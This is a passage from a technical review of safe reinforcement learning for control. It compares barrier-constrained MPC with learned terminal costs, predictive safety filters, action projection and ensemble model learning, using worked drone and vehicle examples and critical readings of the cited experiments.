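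A controller that plans only one step ahead ignores all later costs, so the terminal cost has to account for them. It also doesn't respond to a wall until the drone could reach it in one step. Braking may no longer help by then, so the barrier constraint has to make the drone brake earlier.

### Limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink

Recall that $h$ is nonnegative exactly on the safe set, so $h(s)$ measures how much safety margin is left. The discrete-time barrier condition limits how much of this margin the system may lose in one step:

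$$h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(s_t)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$ and $\alpha(y)\le y$. Because $\alpha$ never exceeds the current margin, the condition keeps the next margin from being negative. A system that starts in the safe set and meets the condition at every step therefore stays there.

Suppose $x$ must stay at or below 3, so that $h=3-x$, and let $\alpha(h)=0.7h$. At $x=2$ the margin $h$ is 1. It can fall by at most 0.7, to 0.3, so the next $x$ can be at most 2.7. From there the margin can fall to 0.09, so $x$ can reach 2.91. In general, for $\alpha(h)=\rho h$ with a decay rate $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the condition becomes $h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\rho)\,h(s_t)$, and the lowest permitted margin shrinks exponentially. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020) note this in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier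 Function*, which adds such constraints to MPC for systems without random disturbances.

The largest permitted $x$, starting from 2, depends on the decay rate as follows:

| After step | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.7$ | $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.70 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.19 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 2.97 | 3.00 |

A small $\rho$ makes the system approach the limit slowly, which is safer but may waste time or energy. With $\rho=1$, the condition reduces to the ordinary constraint $h(s_{t+1})\ge0$, which has no effect until the next step would cross the limit. The linear form also applies when a disturbance has pushed the system past the limit. At $x=3.1$ the margin is $-0.1$, and with $\rho=0.7$ the margin must rise to at least $-0.03$ in the next step.

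A barrier constraint makes up for a short horizon only if its decay rate $\rho$ suits the system's ability to brake. For example, the drone might be flying straight toward a wall one metre away, with ten steps a second and no wind. With $\rho=0.2$ it may cover 20 centimetres in the first step and 16 in the next. If it uses the full first allowance, it has to slow from 2 to 1.6 metres per second, a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, which a quadrotor can manage. With $\rho=0.7$ it may cover 70 centimetres and then 21. If it again uses the full first allowance, it has to slow from 7 to 2.1 metres per second in a tenth of a second, at about five times the acceleration of gravity. No ordinary drone can do this, so the second step has no solution. The formal definition of a control barrier function rules this out by requiring that an action satisfying the condition exists.

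With unbounded gusts, no action satisfies the condition for certain. Airaldi and colleagues therefore require it to hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/N$ at each step, so that every step gets an equal allowance from the run-wide risk $\varepsilon$. They keep the original $N$ in this allowance even though the controller now plans only $\bar N$ steps ahead. In the optimisation problem, the sampled gusts replace the probability:

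$$V_\theta(s)=\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{\bar N-1}}\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\bar N-1}\ell\big(x^{(i)}_k,u_k\big)+V^{\mathrm f}_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_{\bar N}\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x^{(i)}_0=s,\quad x^{(i)}_{k+1}=f\big(x^{(i)}_k,u_k,w^{(i)}_k\big),\quad h\big(x^{(i)}_{k+1}\big)-h\big(x^{(i)}_k\big)\ge-\alpha_\theta\big(h(x^{(i)}_k)\big)$$

for every sample $i$ and every step $k$, with each $u_k$ within its limits. The actions $u_k$ carry no index $i$, because one plan has to serve all $M$ futures. Airaldi and colleagues prove that a large enough $M$ gives the required probability at each step, on the assumption that the problem always has a solution.

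The subscript in $\alpha_\theta$ indicates that $\alpha$ is learnable. Choosing $\alpha$ by hand requires trading safety against performance again for each system. Q-learning instead adjusts $\alpha$ based on the resulting costs, including penalties for constraint violations.

### Two forms of terminal cost

The terminal cost must approximate all cost beyond a very short horizon, yet be simple enough for the solver to minimise in real time. Airaldi and colleagues use two forms from earlier work, one for convex problems and one for non-convex ones.

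For a linear system with quadratic costs and linear constraints, the optimal value function is convex and piecewise quadratic: it consists of quadratic pieces joined together into one bowl. This remains true under Gaussian disturbances that have zero mean and are uncorrelated over time. A small neural network can reproduce this shape exactly:

$$V^{\mathrm f}_\theta(x)=\sum_{j} v_j\,\max\big(0,\;W_j x+b_j\big)^2,\qquad v_j\ge0,\quad b_j<0.$$

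Each unit $j$ adds zero cost on one side of a boundary and a quadratically growing cost on the other. Since the $b_j$ are negative, the total is zero at the origin, where the system should settle. In one dimension, the function $\max(0,x-1)^2+4\max(0,x-2)^2$ is 0 up to $x=1$, 1 at $x=2$ and 8 at $x=3$. The second unit makes the cost rise more steeply near the limit, where the controller will soon have to take high-cost action. The restrictions on $v_j$ and $b_j$ keep the function convex for any learned values, so the solver can still find the best plan reliably.

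For nonconvex problems, they use a quadratic function whose coefficients come from neural networks:

$$V^{\mathrm f}_\theta(x,c)=\big(x-x^{\mathrm f}_\theta(c)\big)^{\!\top}L_\theta(c)\,L_\theta(c)^{\!\top}\big(x-x^{\mathrm f}_\theta(c)\big).$$

The context $c$ contains whatever is known when planning begins, such as the measured state, earlier actions or a reference path. One network maps $c$ to a target state $x^{\mathrm f}_\theta$, and another maps it to a triangular matrix $L_\theta$ that sets the weight on each deviation from the target. The cost uses the product $L_\theta L_\theta^\top$, so it is never negative. Near the left wall, for instance, the networks could place the target further to the right and put more weight on sideways speed.

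The solver evaluates both networks once, before planning, and then minimises an ordinary quadratic terminal cost, so it never has to optimise through either network. That cost can be accurate only near the present situation, but the controller computes a new one at every step. Airaldi and colleagues use only the piecewise quadratic form in their experiment.

### The test on a two-state system

The simulated system has two state variables and two actions:

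$$s_{t+1}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0.4\\-0.1&1\end{bmatrix}s_t+\begin{bmatrix}1&0.05\\0.5&1\end{bmatrix}a_t+\begin{bmatrix}0.03\\0.01\end{bmatrix}w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is normally distributed noise. Both state variables must stay between $-3$ and 3, which gives four barrier constraints, and each action is limited to 0.5 in either direction. The cost is quadratic in the state and the action, plus 1,000 for each unit by which the state exceeds a limit. An episode lasts 30 steps.

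The learning controller plans one step ahead with $M=32$ samples. Its terminal cost has 16 units with random initial values, and all four decay rates start at 0.7. The preprint by Airaldi and colleagues describes this value as arbitrary, representing a barrier not tuned to the problem. Ten agents with different random seeds each trained for 1,000 episodes. To explore, the controller adds a random linear term to its objective, which pushes the plan in a random direction but keeps the barrier constraints in place. The size and probability of these pushes shrink by 0.3% per episode, to about 5% of their initial values by the end.

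For comparison, Airaldi and colleagues ran a non-learning controller with the same 32 samples but a horizon of 12 steps, which they had found long enough to reach the lowest achievable cost. By the formulas above, this controller must satisfy 1,536 barrier constraints at each time step, compared with 128 for the learning controller.

Over 1,000 evaluation episodes, the two controllers had very similar costs, but the one with the learned terminal cost needed almost two orders of magnitude less solver time. During training, its terminal cost moved close to the true optimal value function, which supports the explanation that the terminal cost had replaced the missing eleven steps. However, the system in this test is small enough that the optimal value function can be computed, so an engineer could compute the terminal cost directly instead of learning it.

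The violation rate was 0.0942% during training. At evaluation it was 0.0839% for one controller and 0.1% for the other, though the wording leaves some doubt about which is which. Neither the paper nor Airaldi's 2026 thesis, which repeats the experiment, specifies whether these are percentages of steps or of episodes, but they are probably percentages of steps. Ten agents trained for 1,000 episodes each, so a percentage of episodes would be a multiple of 0.01%, which 0.0942% is not. The rates do match whole numbers of violations if each 30-step episode is counted as 31 states, including the initial one. In training, 292 violations in 310,000 states give 0.0942%. In 1,000 evaluation episodes, 26 and 31 violations in 31,000 states give 0.0839% and 0.1%.

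A violation rate per step can look much smaller than a rate per episode. Between 0.1% and 3.1% of episodes were unsafe, depending on whether the 31 violations all fell in one episode or each fell in a different one. Each evaluation episode also starts on the boundary of the region from which the system can be kept safe, and the cost then pulls the state toward the origin, so the risk in the first few steps is probably well above the average over all 31 states. The difference between 26 and 31 violations is small enough to be chance.

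No theorem guarantees these rates. Airaldi and colleagues chose 32 samples because that number worked well enough in their test, not because it met their bound, and they specify no target $\varepsilon$ for the experiment. They also added slack variables to the barrier constraints.

Slack is necessary here even without noise. At the corner of the safe set where both variables equal 3, the first variable would rise to 4.2 in the next step with no control action. The strongest permitted action lowers this to 3.675, which is still above the limit of 3. The four functions used as barriers therefore do not meet the formal definition on the whole safe set, whatever the decay rates. Airaldi and colleagues keep each decay rate between 0 and 1 during learning and conclude that the barriers remain valid, but this only satisfies the condition on $\alpha$ and does not guarantee that a suitable action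 exists. The one-step controller depends on its terminal cost to keep the system away from states where no such action exists.

The experiment also doesn't show how much each of the two additions contributes, because both controllers have barrier constraints and Airaldi and colleagues report no one-step controller without a learned terminal cost. The test does support the claim that a learned terminal cost can replace most of the horizon with little loss when the dynamics are known exactly and the samples come from the true noise distribution. It is an open question whether this carries over to a drone, with nonlinear dynamics and gusts known only from records. The thesis still lists nonlinear systems as future work. Airaldi (2025) released the code and simulation results as *Source code for the publication*, so others can extend the test.

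### Four drones changing places

*Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions* (Do Nascimento, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2024) had already combined sampled disturbances with barrier constraints, but without learning. It assumes that the disturbance's distribution is fixed but unknown and that the controller has only samples of it, such as historical data. In the paper's example, four drones have to swap places without colliding. The barrier functions depend on the distances between drones, so each drone's safe region moves as the others fly.

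The controller uses a three-step horizon, 119 scenarios and a decay rate of 0.2, which makes the drones start avoiding each other early. The smallest barrier value during the manoeuvre was 0.0054. It never became negative, so the drones did not violate the collision constraint, but they had almost no margin left at their closest point.

The paper is inconsistent about where the barrier constraint applies. According to the abstract, the controller imposes it only on the first predicted step. The algorithm's optimisation problem includes it at every step of the horizon, but the drone example again constrains only the first action. The choice affects safety and computing time. Constraining only the first step involves fewer decision variables, so the theory requires fewer scenarios for the same guarantee, and the solver has fewer constraints to check. However, the later part of the plan may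 then pass through states where two drones are too close, making its predicted cost too low. Airaldi and colleagues apply the constraint along the whole shortened horizon, but their experiment uses a horizon of one step, where the two versions are the same.

The drone example is more demanding than the two-state system because it has several vehicles and constraints that change over time. It supports using sampled barrier constraints for collision avoidance, though it is only one example. Its decay rate and costs were chosen by hand, so it does not show what happens when a learner adjusts them.

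### Learning a richer barrier

A single decay rate per constraint can't adapt to the drone's situation. It might be better to let the drone approach a wall quickly when it is flying slowly and has a clear path ahead, and cautiously otherwise. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri, 2025) compares three ways to let the rate vary.

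In the simplest version, the optimiser chooses a decay rate for each constraint at each predicted step, with a penalty for departing from a reference value. The reference value and the size of the penalty are learned for each pair of constraint and step, so a six-step horizon with three obstacles needs 36 learnable parameters. Alternatively, a neural network can compute the rates from the predicted state and the barrier values, which makes the number of parameters independent of the horizon. Such a network may produce rates that jump from one step to the next, so Dzhumageldyev and colleagues also try a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

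The tests use a simulated object that moves in a plane and has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. With one fixed obstacle and a horizon of one step, training reduced the total cost from 21,712 to 7,156 for the version with optimised rates, and from 21,892 to 6,627 for the neural network. Before training, the object headed straight for the obstacle and slid along its edge, whereas afterwards it steered around it from further away.

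In the version with optimised rates, the learned barrier parameters hardly changed, so nearly all of its improvement must have come from the terminal cost, which was also learnable. The neural network did 7% better, and its rates varied sensibly, falling as the object neared the obstacle and rising once it had passed. Learning the barrier may therefore be worthwhile too, but the terminal cost accounted for most of the gain in this test.

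The harder test has one fixed and two moving obstacles and a horizon of six steps. Before training, the controller with the feedforward network hit a moving obstacle at two successive steps because slack variables let it violate the barrier constraints in exchange for a penalty. After training, it avoided the obstacle, with a total cost of 15,194. The recurrent network achieved a total cost of 14,026 and needed about 170 fewer training episodes, though Dzhumageldyev and colleagues say that this needs further tests.

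All of these simulations use known dynamics and no random disturbance, so they show that a more flexible barrier can improve performance, but not that it stays safe in wind. A learned rate that lets the object pass closer to an obstacle, as the recurrent network did, reduces the margin that might be needed in a gust.

### Moving the averaging out of the controller

Even with a one-step horizon, the controller of Airaldi and colleagues evaluates its terminal cost at 32 predicted states for every candidate action. Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control*, avoid this by learning the expected cost from what they call the postdecision state, rather than from the state after the gust has struck. The postdecision state is the state that the action would produce without a gust.

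In the wall example, the ordinary value function is 44 joules at the position the drone would reach without a gust, and the controller has to average over gusts to find the expected cost of 60 joules. A postdecision value function is fitted to the costs that followed in simulated flights with gusts, so it is already 60 joules at that position. The controller can therefore plan with a single undisturbed trajectory and still account for how gusts affect later cost.

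Li and Lee fit the function with a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns an estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard deviation is large where data are sparse, so it represents epistemic uncertainty about the learned cost. Their terminal cost is $\mu+\kappa\sigma$. A positive $\kappa$ raises the terminal cost of poorly explored states, so the controller avoids them.

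In a simulated chemical reactor with a randomly drifting feed concentration, the method with $\kappa=3$ reduced the squared tracking error by an average of 80.5% over five random seeds, ranging from 77% to 86%. The comparison controller was a weak baseline because it had the same short horizon and no terminal cost. A longer horizon or a simple hand-made terminal cost might have removed part of the difference. Li and Lee scored each new controller on the same disturbance sequences and discarded it if its error had risen. This selection rule partly explains the steady improvement with $\kappa=3$, and they did not apply it to the runs with $\kappa=0$ and $\kappa=-3$. In one seed, a controller with $\kappa=0$ reached a lower error than the final one with $\kappa=3$, though only after several setbacks.

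The saving in computation weakens the safety constraint, because Li and Lee's controller checks its constraints only on the undisturbed trajectory. The reactor stayed well within its limits in their simulations, but they acknowledge that penalties and soft constraints on such predictions do not guarantee that the disturbed plant will stay within those limits. A learned average can replace samples in the cost because only the expectation matters there, but the constraint still needs samples because it depends on rare gusts that an average hides. A designer could therefore use a postdecision terminal cost and keep the samples only for the barrier condition, a combination that neither group has tested.

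## Keeping a free policy and correcting its actions with a predictive filter

The controllers described so far choose every action by solving an optimisation problem, so whatever they learn has to fit into a problem that a solver can handle in a tenth of a second. A safety filter removes this restriction, so the policy can be a large neural network trained with any RL algorithm. A separate MPC problem checks each action the policy proposes and changes it as little as possible.

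Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, argue that keeping a system safe is generally simpler than controlling it well, so it makes sense to give the two jobs to different modules. Safety can also be checked over a shorter horizon. A car is safe if it can still brake in time, whereas a comfortable ride requires planning further ahead. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, add that the learner can optimise a reward that can be measured but not written as a formula, which MPC cannot do. The filter also does not depend on the task, so it can stay in place when the policy changes, and it could even correct a human, such as a student driver.

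### A plan that has to end somewhere safe

Let $a^{\mathrm{prop}}$ be the action that the policy proposes. In its simplest form, without disturbances, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\lVert u_0-a^{\mathrm{prop}}\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0=s_t,\;\; x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\;\; x_k\in C,\;\; x_N\in S^{\mathrm f},$$

with every $u_k$ within the actuator limits, and applies $u_0$. The terminal set $S^{\mathrm f}$ contains states from which a simple, known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the drone, it could be hovering anywhere inside the corridor.

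This problem does not include battery use. The actions after $u_0$ form a backup plan, which shows that the drone can still reach safety after the first action. If such a plan exists after the proposed action, the smallest possible distance is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged.

When the solver finds no plan of full length, Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm shortens the horizon by one step for each step since the last success. If the model is correct, the rest of the last certified plan solves this shorter problem, so the filter can always fall back on it. That plan ends with the drone in the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over.

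### One correction in the corridor

This example covers only the drone's sideways motion, with an acceleration of at most 4 metres per second squared in either direction and ten time steps a second. The right wall is 100 centimetres from the centreline. The drone is 70 centimetres to the right of the centreline and moving toward that wall at 1.2 metres per second. The policy's proposed action is to accelerate toward the wall at 2 metres per second squared.

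A tenth of a second later, this action would put the drone at 83 centimetres with a speed of 1.4 metres per second. Even braking as hard as possible, it would need another 25 centimetres to stop, 8 more than it has. With no acceleration, it would be at 82 centimetres with a speed of 1.2 metres per second and could stop in 18 centimetres, exactly at the wall. Any acceleration toward the wall would move the stopping point past it, so zero is the safe action closest to the proposed one, and the filter applies it.

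At the next step, full braking is the only safe action left, so the filter applies it for three steps, regardless of what the policy proposes. If the policy had originally proposed braking gently at 1 metre per second squared, the drone could have stopped at 97 centimetres, and the filter would not have intervened.

This plan has no margin. If a gust moved the drone 5 centimetres toward the wall during the first step, the drone would end up 5 centimetres past the wall even with full braking.

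### Certifying actions under random gusts

Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter allows for uncertainty about the model's parameters and is designed to keep the whole run safe with a stated probability, but it assumes that the system has no random disturbances. The version by Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues allows for such disturbances, even unbounded ones.

It plans a nominal trajectory $z$ with a linear model and no gusts, and a feedback rule $K$ pulls the real drone back toward it. The applied action is $v+K(s-z)$, where $v$ is the planned action. The deviation $e=s-z$ then follows

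$$e_{t+1}=(A+BK)\,e_t+w^{\mathrm{model}}_t+w_t,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the matrices of the linear model, $w^{\mathrm{model}}$ is the model's error and $w$ is the gust. Before the run, the designer computes a set that contains $e$ with the required probability at every step. The filter keeps the nominal trajectory far enough from the walls for this whole set to fit. It therefore plans one trajectory instead of the 32 or 200 that a scenario-based controller needs.

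Suppose the feedback removes a fifth of the deviation at each step, while a new gust adds a random shift with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. The standard deviation of $e$ then settles at $3/\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=5$ centimetres. If the gusts are normally distributed, a margin of 10 centimetres contains the deviation with 95% probability. If the designer knows only their variance, Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, gives a margin of 22 centimetres for the same probability.

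The gusts must also be independent and identically distributed, an assumption that real wind can badly violate. If a gust in the example kept the same strength for several seconds, the deviation would build up to five times a single shift, with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres instead of 5. The 10-centimetre margin would then be too small about half the time. The controller of Airaldi and colleagues avoids this assumption by sampling whole gust sequences.

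The model error must lie inside a bounded set with a known probability. This is multiplied by the probability for the gusts, so 99% for each gives about 98% overall. If the bound on the model error is wrong, the certificate is also wrong.

Under these assumptions, Wabersich and colleagues prove that if the filter's problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, and the chance constraints hold at every step whatever actions the policy proposes. As in the scheme of Sun and colleagues, the filter never resets the nominal trajectory to the measured state, so the probabilities are those calculated at the start of the run. They also apply to each step separately, so the theorem does not bound the risk over a whole run.

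In one test of the filter, a simulated car learned to follow a winding path on a narrow road. The model and the 98% set came from 30 seconds of recorded driving, and the set tightened the limit on sideways position from 1 metre to 0.87 metres. The filter planned 30 steps, or three seconds, ahead. The car often left the road during the first 30 learning episodes without the filter, but stayed on it in every episode when the filter was used. Corrections became much rarer as learning progressed. Averaged over 100 experiments, the filtered learner converged slightly more slowly and ended with slightly worse performance on its objective.

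### Training a policy that no longer needs the filter

A small on-board computer may not be able to solve an MPC problem at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses MPC to guide training and removes it afterwards.

Pfrommer and colleagues' policy explores by drawing each action from a normal distribution. The guide searches for the closest distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that keeps the probability of an unsafe state below $\varepsilon$ at each step of the horizon. Because the dynamics are linear, the predicted states are also normally distributed, and the chance constraints have an exact formula once $\varepsilon$ is divided among the sides of the safe set using Boole's inequality. They decided against sampling because a small $\varepsilon$ would require too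 many samples and make the problem nonconvex.

The learner then maximises the reward $r$ minus a penalty for corrections:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a)-\beta\,d\big(\pi^{\mathrm{safe}}_\theta(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big],$$

where $d$ measures how far the guide moved the distribution and $\beta$ is positive. Their main theorem states that a policy that maximises this objective needs no corrections, except in states that it visits with probability zero. The proof is by contradiction. If the best policy still needed corrections, another policy could propose the corrected distributions itself. It would earn the same reward without the penalty, and so score higher.

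The theorem assumes bounded rewards and a policy class rich enough to approximate any normally distributed policy. More importantly, it concerns the global maximum, which gradient ascent may not reach. It also assumes that the dynamics are known, linear and free of disturbances, so the policy's own random actions are the only source of uncertainty. It therefore does not show that a policy can do without its guide in gusting wind.

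In the experiment, a simulated quadrotor moves in a vertical plane, with its dynamics linearised around hovering. It must stay close to the ground without touching it or tilting by more than 0.5 radians. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a horizon of 15 steps and $\beta=1.5$, there were no violations in a million training steps. The theory allows up to 10,000 unsafe states on average, but the guide used slightly smaller safe sets than the task required, which left room to recover. The trained policy still completed a full episode of 250 steps (five seconds of flight) without the guide. These results cover the best five of ten random seeds, which is common practice in RL but poorly suited to a claim about safety, since the worst seeds matter most.

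### What the learner misses when a filter changes its actions

Supporters of the controller-as-policy design object that the closest safe action is not always the best one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that filtering a policy learned by Q-learning can therefore make it suboptimal, even if the learned values are correct for every safe action.

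Suppose two rotors should together produce a thrust of 2, preferably all from the first, so the goal is to minimise $Q=(a_1-2)^2+4(a_1+a_2-2)^2$. The best actions are $a_1=2$ and $a_2=0$, which give $Q=0$. If safety requires $a_1\le 1$, the filter changes the pair to $(1,0)$, which produces too little thrust and gives $Q=5$. The best safe pair is $(1,1)$, which gives $Q=1$. Gros and colleagues recommend minimising $Q$ directly over the safe actions, which an MPC policy with constraints already does.

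For policy-gradient methods, they instead correct the gradient by differentiating through the filter. In the example, this removes the part of the gradient that would change $a_1$ and keeps the part that would change $a_2$. Learning then raises $a_2$ to 1, which gives the best safe pair.

Removing part of the gradient can also stop learning. In the corridor example, the filter changes proposals of 1, 2 and 4 metres per second squared to zero, so all three lead to the same next state and cost. If the best action were to brake gently, a policy that proposed 2 would get no signal to lower its proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and compare two ways to address it.

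The learner can treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first case, an accurate action-value function is constant across all proposals that the filter maps to the same action. In the second, the learner differentiates through the filter, and the derivative is exactly zero in directions that change the proposal but not the filtered action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both approaches have the same optimal value. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, the parameter updates are also identical.

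For deterministic policies, the two approaches performed differently in practice. Markgraf and colleagues tested them on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. Differentiating through the filter did clearly worse on the last three, partly because several training runs did not converge. Treating the filter as part of the environment avoided this problem, probably because an imperfectly learned value function is never completely flat.

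The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. With a weight of 1, if the filter changes the action to 0, the penalty is 4 for a proposal of 2 and 1 for a proposal of 1, so the learner again has a reason to lower its proposal. With similar penalties added, differentiating through the filter matched or beat the environment approach on all four tasks, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The penalty weight also needs careful tuning, since large weights made the environment approach much worse on the pendulum.

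*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a filter need not reduce long-run performance. The paper assumes a perfect filter, which blocks an action exactly when it could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. If this filter stays on during and after training, any policy that is optimal in the filtered environment performs as well as the best safe policy.

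The theorem is compatible with the objection of Gros and colleagues. In the rotor example, a learner that experiences the filter's effect can learn that proposing $(1,1)$ leads to a lower cost than proposing $(2,0)$. The theorem also doesn't contradict the higher cost in the car simulation, because Wabersich and colleagues compared their filtered learner with an unsafe one. But it applies only if learning converges to an optimum, and action aliasing can prevent that. It also requires failure to have zero probability, which no action achieves under unbounded gusts, so a perfect filter in this sense does not exist for the drone.

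Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot in two tasks, with five random seeds each. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the robot could stop safely. It allowed no violations during training, and the final returns (total rewards) matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered learner. The other filter used a learned estimate of whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

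### Training with and without the filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They trained policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, along a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. They trained some policies with a predictive filter and a penalty of weight $\alpha$ on corrections, and others without a filter, in some cases with a penalty for violations. The maximum return was 250.

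| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Unsafe training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, $\alpha=0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

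The policies trained with a small penalty came to depend on the filter. With $\alpha=1$, the return was the highest in the table while the filter was on, but it fell by 85% when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off. With $\alpha=10$, the average return was the same either way, but returns varied much more between flights without the filter. In Pfrommer and colleagues' theorem, any positive penalty is enough, but in this experiment the size of the penalty mattered a great deal, and every policy still broke constraints without the filter, even at $\alpha=100$.

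Filtering during training mainly made the training itself safer, and the remaining violations came from slack variables in the filter. It improved final performance only slightly. The best filtered policy beat the plain one by 14 points, but a simple penalty for violations, with no filter during training, achieved 10 of those points. Filtering made each training step about five times slower, but the fastest unfiltered learner needed 1.8 times as many steps as the fastest filtered one to exceed a return of 200.

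Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained policies in a more realistic simulator and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie with the filter on. The average return was 316 for the policy trained with the filter and $\alpha=1$, 312 for one trained with a violation penalty, and 264 for one trained with neither. The filter worked in practice on the real drone, but without a strict guarantee, because they set aside outliers and used an error bound smaller than the largest model error they had measured.

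Whether to train with the filter on may also depend on the application. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024), which includes Crazyflie flights, describes filtering from the start as safer but slower to train than adding the filter afterwards, and recommends neither in general. *FAITH* (2026), which learns the filter itself for systems with many state variables, found that the return fell when the policy did not train through the filter, which favours training with it.

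### Filters on real machines and cheaper filters

A predictive filter can be added to a policy that was trained without one. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) does this for a construction vehicle. The policy learns in a detailed simulator without safety rules, and a filter with a simpler model and a conservative error margin then enforces the constraints. According to the paper, correcting only the next action can make the vehicle oscillate, because the policy keeps moving it toward the limit and the filter keeps moving it back. Correcting the actions over the whole horizon reduces this oscillation, but the filter then has to predict the policy's later outputs.

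The largest machine in the recent tests is a full-size electric car with a motor at each wheel. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) trains a neural network to represent this car's safe set and tests it in shared-control racing on a closed course. Nobody can compute the exact safe set, so the paper measures the network's accuracy against a larger network with more training, but this comparison would miss any error the two networks share.

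Two other designs avoid solving a full MPC problem at every step after training. In *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025) use MPC during training to set limits on the actions. At deployment, a light filter interpolates between actions already certified as safe, using a bound on how quickly the system's behaviour can change between nearby states. The safety guarantee covers states close to those seen in training and assumes bounded disturbances. They tested the design on a simulated flexible aircraft wing in turbulence. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the predictive filter with a small learned optimisation problem. This needs much less computation per step and no explicit model, but its safety certificate does not yet cover uncertainty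 about the system.

A filter can also use a model that the learner is still improving. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that predicts with an ensemble of neural networks and requires every backup plan to stay where the networks largely agree. The filter measures certainty as the share of the predicted variance that comes from randomness in the system rather than from disagreement between the networks. If gusts contribute a variance of 4 and disagreement contributes 1, the share is 0.8. If disagreement contributes 12 instead, the share is 0.25, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would reject the plan.

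As the learner collects data, the networks' predictions agree over a larger region and the filter permits more actions. The method needs a safe controller to collect the first data, and its theory assumes bounded disturbances. In simulated benchmarks, a simplified version made exploration substantially safer than earlier filters based on neural networks did, and its returns were similar to those of a standard learner without a filter.

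## Learning the model as well and planning through sampled rollouts

Nearly all the controllers and filters above need a designer to supply a model of the system and a description of the safe set, but often neither is available. A robot sent into an unmapped building starts without the locations of the obstacles, and it may also lack a model of how its wheels slip on the floor. Kaypak and colleagues add that even a designer who knows the limits may struggle to derive a valid barrier function from them. For example, the four hand-written barriers in the two-state system of Airaldi and colleagues fail the formal definition at a corner of the safe set.

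The third design therefore learns both the model and the safe set from recorded experience. It plans by simulating many random futures, or rollouts, inside the learned model.

### Predicting with an ensemble of networks

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a 2018 method by Chua and colleagues, trains five networks that each take a state and an action and output a mean and a variance for the next state. The training loss for each recorded step is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, plus the logarithm of that variance. Suppose the predicted mean is 3 centimetres off. With a predicted standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the loss is $9/1+\ln 1=9$. With 3 centimetres it is $9/9+\ln 9\approx3.2$, and with 10 centimetres it is $9/100+\ln 100\approx4.7$. The loss is highest when the predicted spread is too small, but it also rises when the spread is too large,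 so training moves the spread toward the typical size of the error.

To score a candidate action sequence, the planner starts 20 particles (simulated copies of the robot) at the measured state. It moves each particle forward by sampling next states from the networks, then averages the 20 total rewards. Before each trial, PETS retrains the networks on all the data collected so far. The first training data come from a trial with random actions.

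PETS learned four simulated tasks in fewer than 100 trials each. On one of them, a running robot called the half-cheetah, it matched two standard methods that learn without a model, using 8 times less data than one and 125 times less than the other. When Chua and colleagues tested simpler models, a single network that predicted no variance did worst, and the full ensemble did best on every task except the easiest. How the particles moved through the ensemble mattered much less than the choice of model.

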